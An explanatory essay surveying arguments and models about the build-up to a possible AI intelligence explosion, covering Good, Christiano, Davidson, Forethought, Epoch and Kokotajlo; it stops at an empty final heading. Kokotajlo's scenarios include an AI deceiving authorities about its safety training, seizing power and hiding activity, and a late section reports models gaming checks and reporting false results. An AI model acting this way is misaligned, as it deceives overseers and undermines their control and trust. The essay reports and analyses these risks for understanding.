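# The build-up before a possible intelligence explosion: the arguments, the indicators and the evidence

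## What an intelligence explosion is and what might come before it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that years of progress take months or less. Nobody has seen one, and nobody knows whether one is possible. The build-up phase is the time before one, when AI becomes more capable, more widely used and more valuable. All of this could happen without an explosion following. Interest in the question has grown because AI companies now use their own models to build the next ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude from "preliminary" evidence that an explosion is possible, and they worry that it would leave society very little time to react. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

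### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many later authors date it to 1965). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI progress, quotes this passage, including its last sentence, in which Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep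 it under control.

Good implied that the process has to repeat, and the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) states this explicitly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. One system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the system that built it.

Economists have since disputed Good's word "unquestionably". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that AI might take over all of AI research but deny that acceleration must follow. Improvements may become harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, or the work may stall because it needs something that AI cannot supply. As an invented example, suppose that AI does all the research at a company, and that each new model does 10 per cent more research in a month than the model before it. If the next improvement of the same size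 takes 20 per cent more work to find, it takes about 9 per cent longer to arrive, and progress slows down. If it takes only 5 per cent more work, it arrives in about 5 per cent less time, and progress speeds up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, had already recast Good's passage as a question about growth rates, asking how much ability a system gains when it applies its ability to improving itself.

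### Four things that often run together

AI research here means all the research and engineering that goes into better models, including coding, experiments and training. AI already helps with it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, describes an employee of a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made by himself.

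The claim that AI can do all of AI research is much bigger. Cunningham and colleagues define this as AI that can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers and at the same cost. They add that AI could have this ability without being used for it. For example, a model might be able to run a laboratory's whole research programme in a country where the regulator requires people to design and approve every training run. The laboratory's research would then not be fully automated, even though the model could do all of it.

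AI does all of the research only once a laboratory hands it over, so that the model picks the experiments, runs them and trains its successor without human involvement. No company claims to have done this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. For example, a company might stop hiring and buying chips, yet make one advance in twelve months, another of equal size in the next nine, and a third in the seven after that. A company that speeds up by doubling its stock of chips every year would not qualify, because its acceleration depends on a growing outside input. Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining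 acceleration, as the example with invented numbers above illustrates, and is not strictly required for it either. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration depends on how strongly better AI raises the output of research, and people may still be doing part of the work.

The debate is harder to follow because people define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Ord uses it for everything from AI helping people who still do nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes gains that quickly die out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also used the term broadly in May, for AI that helps to speed up AI research. A month later, Anthropic reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement therefore began years ago on Ord's definition but has not begun on Anthropic's, so readers can learn little from a headline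 announcing that it has started unless they know which definition is meant.

"Intelligence explosion" has a similar range of meanings. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research non-profit Forethought, applies the term when a loop of AI building better AI makes progress "very fast". Chan and colleagues require years of advances in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the strictest sense, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Equations can behave this way, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally, since some limit would make the equations stop fitting first. Observers could hope to check only the second of these definitions, though Chan and colleagues acknowledge that turning it into a precise test is still an open problem.

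In that sense, according to Chan and colleagues, an explosion driven by better software alone requires self-sustaining acceleration. The acceleration must also last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that end early because AI has been speeding up work on something with little room for improvement. For instance, if the low-level code that runs on a chip is already 50 per cent efficient, its efficiency can at most double.

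### What goes into AI progress

Six inputs come up again and again in the dispute. "Compute" is the field's word for computing power.

- Researchers, of whom the leading companies employ thousands, think of ideas, write the code and interpret the results.
- Experimental compute is the computing power on which they try those ideas out, and by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite it took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.
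- Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model, which can last three months or more.
- Inference compute runs the finished model, whether for customers or for the company's own research.
- Data is what the model learns from: internet text, demonstrations by experts and, more recently, the model's own attempts at problems with checkable answers.
- Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into capability, and progress in them shows up as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level.

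Algorithms have improved a great deal. By one simple measure reported by Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between its release in 2019 and 2026.

Automation matters so much to the argument because it would let inference compute do the work of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They divide the roughly ten trillion tokens (word fragments) it can generate a day by the 500,000 or so that models used on a set of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Since a day's research could easily take ten times more or fewer tokens, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI with the skill of an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models do, which nobody can yet confirm. It also covers only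 labour, and all of these AI researchers would have to share the same experimental compute.

An AI workforce could supply labour and algorithms, and perhaps much of the data, but chips come from factories. Chan and colleagues therefore treat software as the faster route to an explosion. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

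### The precursor argument

Good's explosion begins with a finished ultraintelligent machine. Planned Obsolescence, in a post from the time of GPT-4, objected that this is too all-or-nothing. Researchers were already handing small tasks to the models they had, which made the next generation a little easier to build. The next generation could take on harder tasks, so researchers would hand over more. On this account AI research speeds up well before any machine surpasses people at everything, and the ordinary-looking progress of the present may be the early part of the curve. The argument has four premises:

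1. AI is improving at the tasks that make up AI research.
2. AI companies will use it for those tasks.
3. This use raises the rate of AI progress.
4. The gain outpaces the growing difficulty of research.

If all four are true, and stay true through enough generations of models, the present is a build-up to an intelligence explosion. If only the fourth is false, AI still makes research more productive than it would be without AI, but the speed-up does not sustain itself.

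The dispute over whether AI capabilities are improving faster, and over what tests of them measure, concerns the first premise. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems managed research tasks of a few seconds in 2023 and now complete some that take experts hours to days. Toner and colleagues divide research work into engineering, such as writing code and fixing bugs, and science, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which experiments are worth the compute. In mid-2025 they found AI most useful in engineering. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, according to Chan and colleagues.

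Toner and colleagues found that AI companies were already using AI in their own research, often before releasing a model to the public. People disagree about whether AI will take over AI research before it takes over much other work. Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect that it will. AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, the first company to automate it would gain a large advantage, and the companies know their own workflows better than any outsider does. People who expect the wider economy to change first doubt that these factors are strong enough to put AI research ahead.

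Studies of how much AI speeds up work inside the companies bear on the third premise, but a large speedup in one task can produce a much smaller one for the whole project. If coding takes up a third of a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes two thirds as long as before, a speedup of 1.5 times. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, made a stronger version of this point in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an article from about the time of GPT-5's launch. He said that automating the research effort would be useful but would not by itself drive enormous progress, because compute would hold it back. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who takes the possibility of an explosion very seriously, agreed that limited compute was the strongest objection to it.

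The fourth premise restates Good's "unquestionably" as a claim that could in principle be measured, and the mathematics of the feedback loop is almost entirely about this premise. Other fields give grounds for doubting it. Chan and colleagues point out that keeping progress at the same rate in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken more and more research labour. For the premise to hold, AI would have to add to the research workforce faster than the problems get harder. Someone who expects growth to stay gradual can accept that AI is improving and that companies will use it, but reject one or both of the remaining premises. Toner and colleagues describe some observers who hold roughly this view and compare AI tools with modern programming languages or with the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

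### Before, during or after

None of the four premises is about the economy outside the AI companies, so people who agree about AI research can still disagree about what everyone else would notice, and when.

Capability, deployment and economic effect are distinct. Capability is what a model can do in tests, and deployment is what people actually use it for. A model may be able to close a company's monthly accounts, but the company has to buy it, connect it to its ledgers and trust it before using it for that. The economic effect comes later, when the hours saved go into producing something else and output, wages or employment change. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not.

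Economic transformation could come before an explosion. Broadly useful AI earns money, which pays for the chips and data that make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle sustain an acceleration even if AI discovered no better algorithms, though they expect it to run more slowly than the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. On this view, offices and factories would already look very different by the time AI could do all of AI research. Some people who hold this view define takeoff, the transition from AI having a modest effect on the world to having an overwhelming one, by how long world output takes to double.

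An intelligence explosion and wider economic change could also arrive together. *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes an explosion in software alone, one that also draws on better chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion in which AI expands chip production as well. A full-stack explosion would involve mines, power stations and construction sites, so it would almost certainly change the rest of the economy too.

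The intelligence explosion could also come before any large effect on the economy. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside them. In a post quoted by Transformer, Stephen McAleer, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, similarly expected progress to be harder to track from outside while AI was automating AI research, and to become obvious to everyone once automated researchers turned to the rest of the economy. Even then the economy might lag. Chan and colleagues allow that AI far beyond human ability might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators have to be satisfied. If the explosion does come first, output and employment figures could look ordinary throughout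 the build-up, and the early signs would be in the records of a handful of companies.

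## The view that the economy changes first

People who hold this view expect AI to transform offices and factories, and raise measured economic growth, before any intelligence explosion begins. They reason from other technologies, where a slightly worse version of a machine usually comes first because it is easier to build. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) applied this to AI, arguing that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful system, somebody will build a very powerful one that people will already put to valuable use. If the strongest AI could double world output in a year, the AI just before it might raise output by half in a year. He expected years to pass between the two, rather than months or decades.

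Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because people acquired technology very suddenly compared with the slow change in their brains. Christiano, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, answers that evolution was not selecting for technology. A trait under selection can change steadily while other traits change in jumps. AI companies aim at usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise steadily. This argument is weaker if a company trains its models mainly for AI research, because their usefulness for other work could then jump.

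Christiano also put the view as a prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He calls this a slow takeoff. If the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling, takeoff is fast. At growth of 3 per cent a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years needs growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even the "slow" path would be extraordinary. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares this definition with an older scale by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one months or years. Much of what Christiano calls slow is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Some critics think output is the wrong thing to measure.

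### The doubling in numbers

A forum post, *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, raises a difficulty with the definition. It divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. If AI's part starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, it hardly affects total output until shortly before it dominates. According to the post, it is hard to draw a plausible curve on which AI shows up in GDP well before superintelligence. One long reply, evidently by Christiano because it revises odds he gave in *Takeoff speeds*, answers the difficulty with a small model.

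This model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, and AI output multiplies by *g* every year. If AI output is *a* at the start of a year, total output grows from 1 + *a* to 1 + *ga* that year. The first one-year doubling begins when 1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which means AI output has reached *a* = 1/(*g* − 2). If *g* is 2 or less, total output never doubles in a year, because AI output at most doubles and human output stays constant. Dividing AI output by *g* four times gives its level four years earlier, and comparing total output at the two dates shows whether a four-year doubling has already taken place. Christiano worked through threefold growth, and the same steps give the other rows.

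| Yearly growth in AI output (*g*) | AI output when the one-year doubling begins | Total output then | Total output four years earlier | Growth over the four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 | 3 | 1.05 | about 2.9-fold |
| 3-fold | 1 | 2 | 1.01 | about 1.98-fold |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | about 1.5-fold |

In this model, the economy completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins only if AI output grows less than about threefold a year. If AI output grows 2.5-fold a year, the economy almost triples in the four years before the one-year doubling begins, so takeoff is slow. If AI output grows fourfold a year, the economy expands by only half in that time, and takeoff is fast. At threefold growth, the economy falls just short of doubling, but only because the model holds human output constant. If human output instead grows by 3 per cent a year, the economy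 grows about 2.2-fold over the four years.

Even in a slow takeoff, most of the change comes late. With threefold growth and human output frozen, total output rises by about 2 per cent in the first of the four years, then by 7, 20 and 50 per cent, and doubles in the year after that. If the doubling year were 2030, output would rise by about 2 per cent in 2026 and 7 per cent in 2027. Anyone who expects both a slow takeoff and explosive growth that soon should therefore expect AI to show up in world growth figures almost at once. Christiano suggested that people find slow takeoff hard to imagine mainly when they expect transformative AI in the 2020s, whereas he thought the 2030s more likely.

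When Christiano wrote the reply, he guessed that revenue from general AI systems was in the billions of dollars, and he thought that AI output was more than tripling each year. On those figures, the simple model would give a fast takeoff, so he raised his probability of one from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. Almost all of that probability was on cases close to the boundary. His probability of much more abrupt scenarios, which he called "teleportation", had fallen below 10 per cent.

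He still gave slow takeoff at least even odds because the model leaves out several factors that would slow takeoff. Chips and large experiments would grow more slowly than AI labour, and investment could not keep rising at the same pace once it reached tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. He put most weight on complementarity, where inputs produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone. Today's AI strongly complements people, who supply whatever it lacks.

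An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose total output is found by taking the square roots of what people and AI could each produce alone, adding them, and squaring the sum. If each could produce 1 alone, they produce 4 together. Suppose also that the AI contribution grows fourfold a year, which gave a fast takeoff in the table. The first one-year doubling of total output still begins when that contribution reaches 0.5. But by then total output has grown about 2.7-fold over the preceding four years, because AI raised it noticeably while AI was still weak, so takeoff is slow.

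AI and people would complement each other if AI handled short tasks well and long ones badly, leaving the long ones to people. Christiano saw perhaps a 30 per cent chance that this form of complementarity would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. Another commenter thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, but agreed that slow takeoff would otherwise look likely.

### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

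Christiano's model takes the growth of AI output as given. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to estimate how fast AI itself would improve. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them.

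World output was about $100 trillion, and about half of it went to workers, so AI that reached the 20 per cent milestone by doing a fifth of their work would already be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson conceded that the 20 per cent figure was fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars could meet a 5 per cent milestone, while by 50 per cent AI might already have transformed the economy.

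Davidson measured the distance between the milestones in effective compute, which is the physical computing power used in a training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Effective compute rises with better algorithms, more computation per dollar, and more spending. Because these three factors multiply together, their growth rates add. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do 20 per cent of them, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

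He then estimated how quickly the world would cross that gap. If AI gave no help, the effective compute in the largest training run would grow about threefold a year and take eight years to increase by a factor of 10,000. When he modelled human investment and its bottlenecks more carefully, the time rose to about 12 years. When he also let AI take over a growing share of software research, chip research and the wider economy, the time fell to about five years. Finally, he ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median time was 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years, and another tenth took more than 12.5.

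Investors are part of this loop. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the model, explains that AI first looks exciting in rigged demonstrations, which persuade investors to pay for bigger training runs. Those runs then produce better AI. Davidson wrote the report in January 2023, before the rush of investment he described.

A gap of about three years would give AI time to change the economy a great deal if companies adopted it about as quickly as was profitable. Davidson did not model adoption. He ignored the delays between developing an AI system and deploying it, and both of his milestones concern what AI could do rather than how widely it is used. He also assumed that research on software and chips would be somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole. In runs where it is much easier, AI has already taken over most AI research by the time it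 could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work. His report therefore makes a strong case that AI will be able to do work worth trillions of dollars before it can do everything, but a weaker case that anyone will have earned that money by then.

### If software alone is too weak

Cheaper computation and bigger budgets depend on factories and finance, while better algorithms mostly do not. Forethought's essay on three types of intelligence explosion separates the loops accordingly. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods, which produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (the machines that print chips). In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories.

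Each loop has a built-in delay: months to train a new model, many months to fit new technology into factories and make a stock of chips, and years to build a new factory. Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in that order, with the earlier ones still running as the later ones start, which gives three kinds of explosion. Forethought describes its numbers as very rough.

| Kind of explosion | Work that AI has automated | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow before physical limits |
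|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | about 75% | about 18 orders of magnitude |
| Full-stack | AI research, chip research and all labour in chip production | about 90% | about 23 orders of magnitude |

The last column gives the possible growth in effective compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For software, Forethought assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts will take about 100,000 times as much computation as a person uses in learning. That leaves five orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Forethought adds another seven, with very wide uncertainty, for learning more efficiently than a human brain. Chip technology could contribute about six more before reaching a physical limit on energy efficiency, and chip production about five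 more with energy from the Earth alone. Capturing all the sun's energy would add another nine.

Forethought gives chip production the best odds of acceleration because factories can multiply. If doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, output keeps pace with the workforce, and any improvement in the robots makes output grow faster than the workforce. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, although innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity. In software, researchers may run out of easy improvements. Forethought's percentages all leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so its overall odds would be lower.

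If software alone is too weak, any explosion also has to draw on better chips, and perhaps on new factories and the investment to build them. Forethought's odds allow a rough estimate of how much of the economy that would involve, assuming that adding a feedback loop never stops an acceleration. By these odds, software alone fails in half of all cases. In half of those failures, AI that also does chip research is enough. In three tenths of them, automated chip production is also needed, and in the remaining fifth nothing accelerates. So an explosion would need robots, mines and building sites in less than a third of the cases where software alone fails. An explosion through software and chip research would still require chipmakers to refit their factories, but the rest of the economy could look much as before.

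Forethought's "gradual" scenario best fits the economy-first view. Software and chip research are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves, so acceleration depends on chip production. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast, with effective compute doubling in months or less. In the "bumpy" scenario, a software explosion comes first and slows down after increasing effective compute about a thousandfold. Factories matter a great deal only later, in the explosions that involve chips.

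### Broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the order in which Forethought expects automation to happen. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, they argue that AI will have its main effect by doing ordinary jobs. The leaders of several AI companies, by contrast, talk mostly about AI curing diseases and speeding up science. A response, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, calls Erdil and Barnett's view a "big-if-true claim" because so many accounts put an intelligence explosion before an industrial one.

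Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. Erdil and Barnett attribute roughly a fifth of that growth, about 0.4 percentage points, to public and private research and development. Around half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They argue that an owner of AI that could do any job would therefore earn most by using it across the economy. Research is also less attractive to a company because most of its benefits go to other people.

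The paper considers the objection that these data understate the value of research because its benefits spread so widely. It argues that even if research explained all the productivity growth that labour and capital leave unexplained, a 1 per cent increase in research spending would raise output by about 0.3 per cent, half the effect of 1 per cent more labour. But these figures come from an economy in which the number of researchers changed slowly, and they are a poor guide to one in which it rises a thousandfold. They also concern where AI earns its money, which is a separate matter from what makes AI improve. A company could earn nearly everything from customer service and accounting and still improve its models mainly through automated research.

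Erdil and Barnett argue that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back AI research in particular. If ideas can only partly replace experiments, adding AI researchers without adding chips will soon achieve little more. For comparison, they take an estimate of how easily American manufacturers can replace labour with capital. If AI research were equally inflexible, a software explosion would end before AI became ten times as efficient. They know of no good estimate for AI research itself, so the calculation shows how soon a bottleneck could limit progress but is not evidence that one exists.

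They also doubt that AI could do a researcher's whole job before it could do most others. Of 14 tasks in a standard description of a medical scientist's work, they judged that only six need nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and only one of those is among the five most important. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will have taken over a large share of routine work. This argument is persuasive for medicine but applies poorly to AI research, where most of the work takes place on computers. Chan and colleagues give this as one reason to expect AI research to be automated early. Erdil and Barnett's stronger point is that AI research also requires long projects and coordination with other people.

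If Erdil and Barnett are right, people without inside information will be able to see the build-up, because waves of automation will displace workers and change public opinion years before growth becomes explosive. They call this process a "general automation explosion", driven mostly by more computing power and wider use of AI. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expects AI to drive substantial economic growth in 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expects this in 10 to 15 years.

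The view also does not require an intelligence explosion at the end. In the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu say they do not find one plausible, yet they expect the economy to double every year or two. Both are co-founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in broad automation being important.

### Keeping the best systems inside

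Companies already use models internally before releasing them. A company that builds a very capable model could keep it for its own research for as long as it expects the next model to be worth more than it could earn by selling this one. The rest of the economy would then have only weaker systems to use.

Christiano's reply lists a version of this among the things that could make takeoff faster. Only a small minority of people work on AI research, but half or more of all AI systems might do so. In that case AI progress would speed up markedly once AI output matched that of millions of people, long before it matched that of billions. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which is less than 1 per cent of the world's workforce.

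Much then depends on how one prices research that a company does for itself. Christiano expected wages in AI research to be at least 10 times the usual level and perhaps 100 times. At those wages, 20 million AI researchers would count the same as 200 million to 2 billion ordinary workers, although nobody would actually be paid those wages. He therefore thought that takeoff would probably be fast on some measures of output and slow on others. He added that it would probably look slow if everything on Earth were valued by what it would eventually be worth. That may save the prediction, but valuing things this way would require knowing what happens inside the companies and what their work will be worth in the future.

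Defenders of the economy-first view can reply that AI laboratories need money for training. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that most work on explosive growth leaves out the laboratories' financial constraints. Suppose a hypothetical company's chips could earn $100 billion a year from customers, and its next round of training costs $60 billion. Unless it finds outside money, the company has to rent out at least 60 per cent of its chips, which leaves at most 40 per cent for its own research. Epoch AI adds that, for the foreseeable future, laboratories will find it more profitable to automate ordinary office work than to build brilliant assistants for scientists. On this account, laboratories sell useful AI to fund their next models, and the economy changes in the process.

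The reply is sound, but the sums involved may be too small to amount to a four-year doubling of the economy. A company that covered its costs with $500 billion of annual revenue would take in only about 0.5 per cent of a $100 trillion world economy. Investors may also provide money before the revenue arrives, as they do in Davidson's model. Christiano thought the biggest question was probably how much revenue AI would earn before transformative AI. He considered a slow takeoff very likely if that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought the speed of takeoff would depend heavily on how investors valued companies' future profits.

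How much money a company needs also depends on which loop it is relying on. For an explosion in software alone, it has to keep its existing chips running and pay its staff while the models improve, and a few patient investors might cover that. New chip factories, power stations and robots cost far more and take years to pay back, so lenders will probably want to see many paying customers first.

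## The view that AI research is automated first

An intelligence explosion driven by better software would need few new factories and perhaps only a few patient investors. Some people therefore expect it to begin inside a handful of AI companies while most workplaces look much as they do now. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that AI has to automate only AI research to start the explosion. In its account, the resulting superintelligence would then solve robotics and speed up other sciences within years, leading to an industrial explosion.

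National statistics could easily miss the start of this. Statisticians generally value a company's in-house research at cost, because nobody buys the result. A laboratory that spends $50 billion a year on its own research would therefore add about the same amount to GDP whether it made one year's worth of progress or ten. The figures also arrive late. The United States publishes its first estimate of output about a month after each quarter ends, so if an explosion began in January and lasted six months, officials would see only one quarterly figure covering any of it before it ended.

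The statistics would still show some of the build-up, however. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are already investing more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Outsiders can see the data centres being built, but they can't see how fast the research inside them is progressing.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues in detail against relying on growth figures. Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was partly criticizing Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. He thinks people who worry about AI should care most about the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk. He expects this to be a drawn-out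 period that could come years before any visible disaster.

He doubts that anything except AI will speed up world economic growth in the next twenty years or so, since space mining, fusion power and 3D printing all seem unlikely to do it. Faster growth would therefore follow advances in AI after some delay. He writes that forecasting AI from growth figures is like forecasting fossil fuel use from the world's temperature.

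Like an acceleration in growth, the point of no return would follow advances in AI, but perhaps different advances and after a different delay. Anyone who expects the two to happen together has to show that they require roughly the same AI abilities and would follow them after roughly the same delay. Kokotajlo is unsure which would come first, and he accepts that growth could accelerate years before the point of no return. He takes this uncertainty as support for his view that the two are only loosely connected.

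He then lists ways the point of no return could come first. A model that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but one copy might be worth the money to direct a political faction. Raising world growth also requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which can take longer than a conquest such as that of Mexico, which took Cortés two years. An AI with harmful goals might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, and many respected people would be saying both things anyway. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, so growth would stay ordinary.

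One scenario, which he calls a "sonic boom", is close to an intelligence explosion. Research tools improve so quickly that by the time one generation has pushed world growth above 3 per cent a year, several better generations exist, and at least one of them is dangerous. In an invented example, a model takes two years to affect growth and a new generation arrives every six months, so growth figures always reflect AI that is four generations old. Most of his other scenarios are about losing control, which could happen without an intelligence explosion. They support the claim that growth lags behind what AI can do, but provide little evidence about whether companies will automate AI research early.

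Kokotajlo also rejects output as a measure of takeoff speed. He would call a takeoff slow if the period before the point of no return brought small failures to learn from, varied AI systems, widespread alarm, many competing projects and a generally strange and fast-changing world. He admits this definition is imprecise.

Two of Kokotajlo's stories show how far his definition of takeoff speed can differ from Christiano's. In the first, weaker AI is already very profitable and everyone is alarmed, but robots and self-driving cars take years to spread. World growth then jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300 per cent, with no period at 30 per cent in between. In the second, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly,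 so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The first story is a fast takeoff and the second a slow one by Christiano's definition, and the reverse is true by Kokotajlo's.

His historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans, while world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth picked up substantially only around 1850. Christiano once described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Taken literally, that would shrink the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 to between 18 months and 15 years.

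The conquests are good evidence that power can shift decisively while world growth stays flat, but they are a weaker guide to AI. Conquest partly moved wealth from some people to others, which a world total does not record, and it was obvious to the conquered without growth figures. The conquests also had no counterpart to automated research, because European ships did not design better ships. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying on the analogy. He wonders whether the internet is the modern counterpart of the ships, in which case the comparable change is already happening.

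Kokotajlo later reported, in the comments on his essay, that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products did. A company could then deploy a model and profit from it in the months or years before a much better one existed. Christiano also objected to the historical precedent, and Kokotajlo took that objection seriously.

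Other readers mostly added to Kokotajlo's case. One pointed to research suggesting that major new technologies can reduce output at first, while firms spend money reorganising. Another suggested that an AI working covertly might avoid payments because they leave a trace, so GDP would not include its activity. A third agreed that growth is the wrong thing to forecast but was not yet convinced that the danger would arrive sooner. Christiano's reply matters most for the order of events. His argument depends on how long users take to profit from a new model, compared with how long its developer takes to build a much better one.

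### Why AI research might come early

Inside an AI company, the first of those delays can almost disappear because the developers are also the users. Researchers can try a new model the day it is ready and report problems to the people who built it. They can also put up with a tool that often fails, as long as it saves time overall.

Companies can use a new model for AI research before releasing it, without having to persuade any customers to adopt it. They also face few rules on such internal use. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover it or do not specify what companies must report. One option they raise is for governments to require independent evaluation before a company uses a model internally, which would remove part of AI research's head start.

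AI companies are also willing to spend heavily on AI for their own use. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites OpenAI figures on the tenth of its researchers who use AI most. Each of them used about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day in early summer, and more than $7,000 worth by late August. Few offices would spend that much on one employee. If the best AI is expensive when it first appears, as Kokotajlo expects, AI research is one of the few kinds of work where it might be worth the price.

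Researchers can also check much of the work by running it. An AI agent can change a piece of training code, run an experiment and see whether the new model learns faster. People then have a reason to trust the result, and the next model can learn from it. In biology, feedback from the real world is slower, noisier and more expensive.

Some early results fit this account. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems have beaten human experts on one AI safety research problem, and in some situations they predict better than experts which research ideas will work. An automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

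But a check is useful only if the system being checked cannot game it. Christiano warns that training for high scores produces models that increasingly cheat (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. An agent that can run an experiment may find a way to report a good number without making a better model, and people then have to spend time discovering that it did. This slows research down, though probably not enough to cancel the advantages.

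### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

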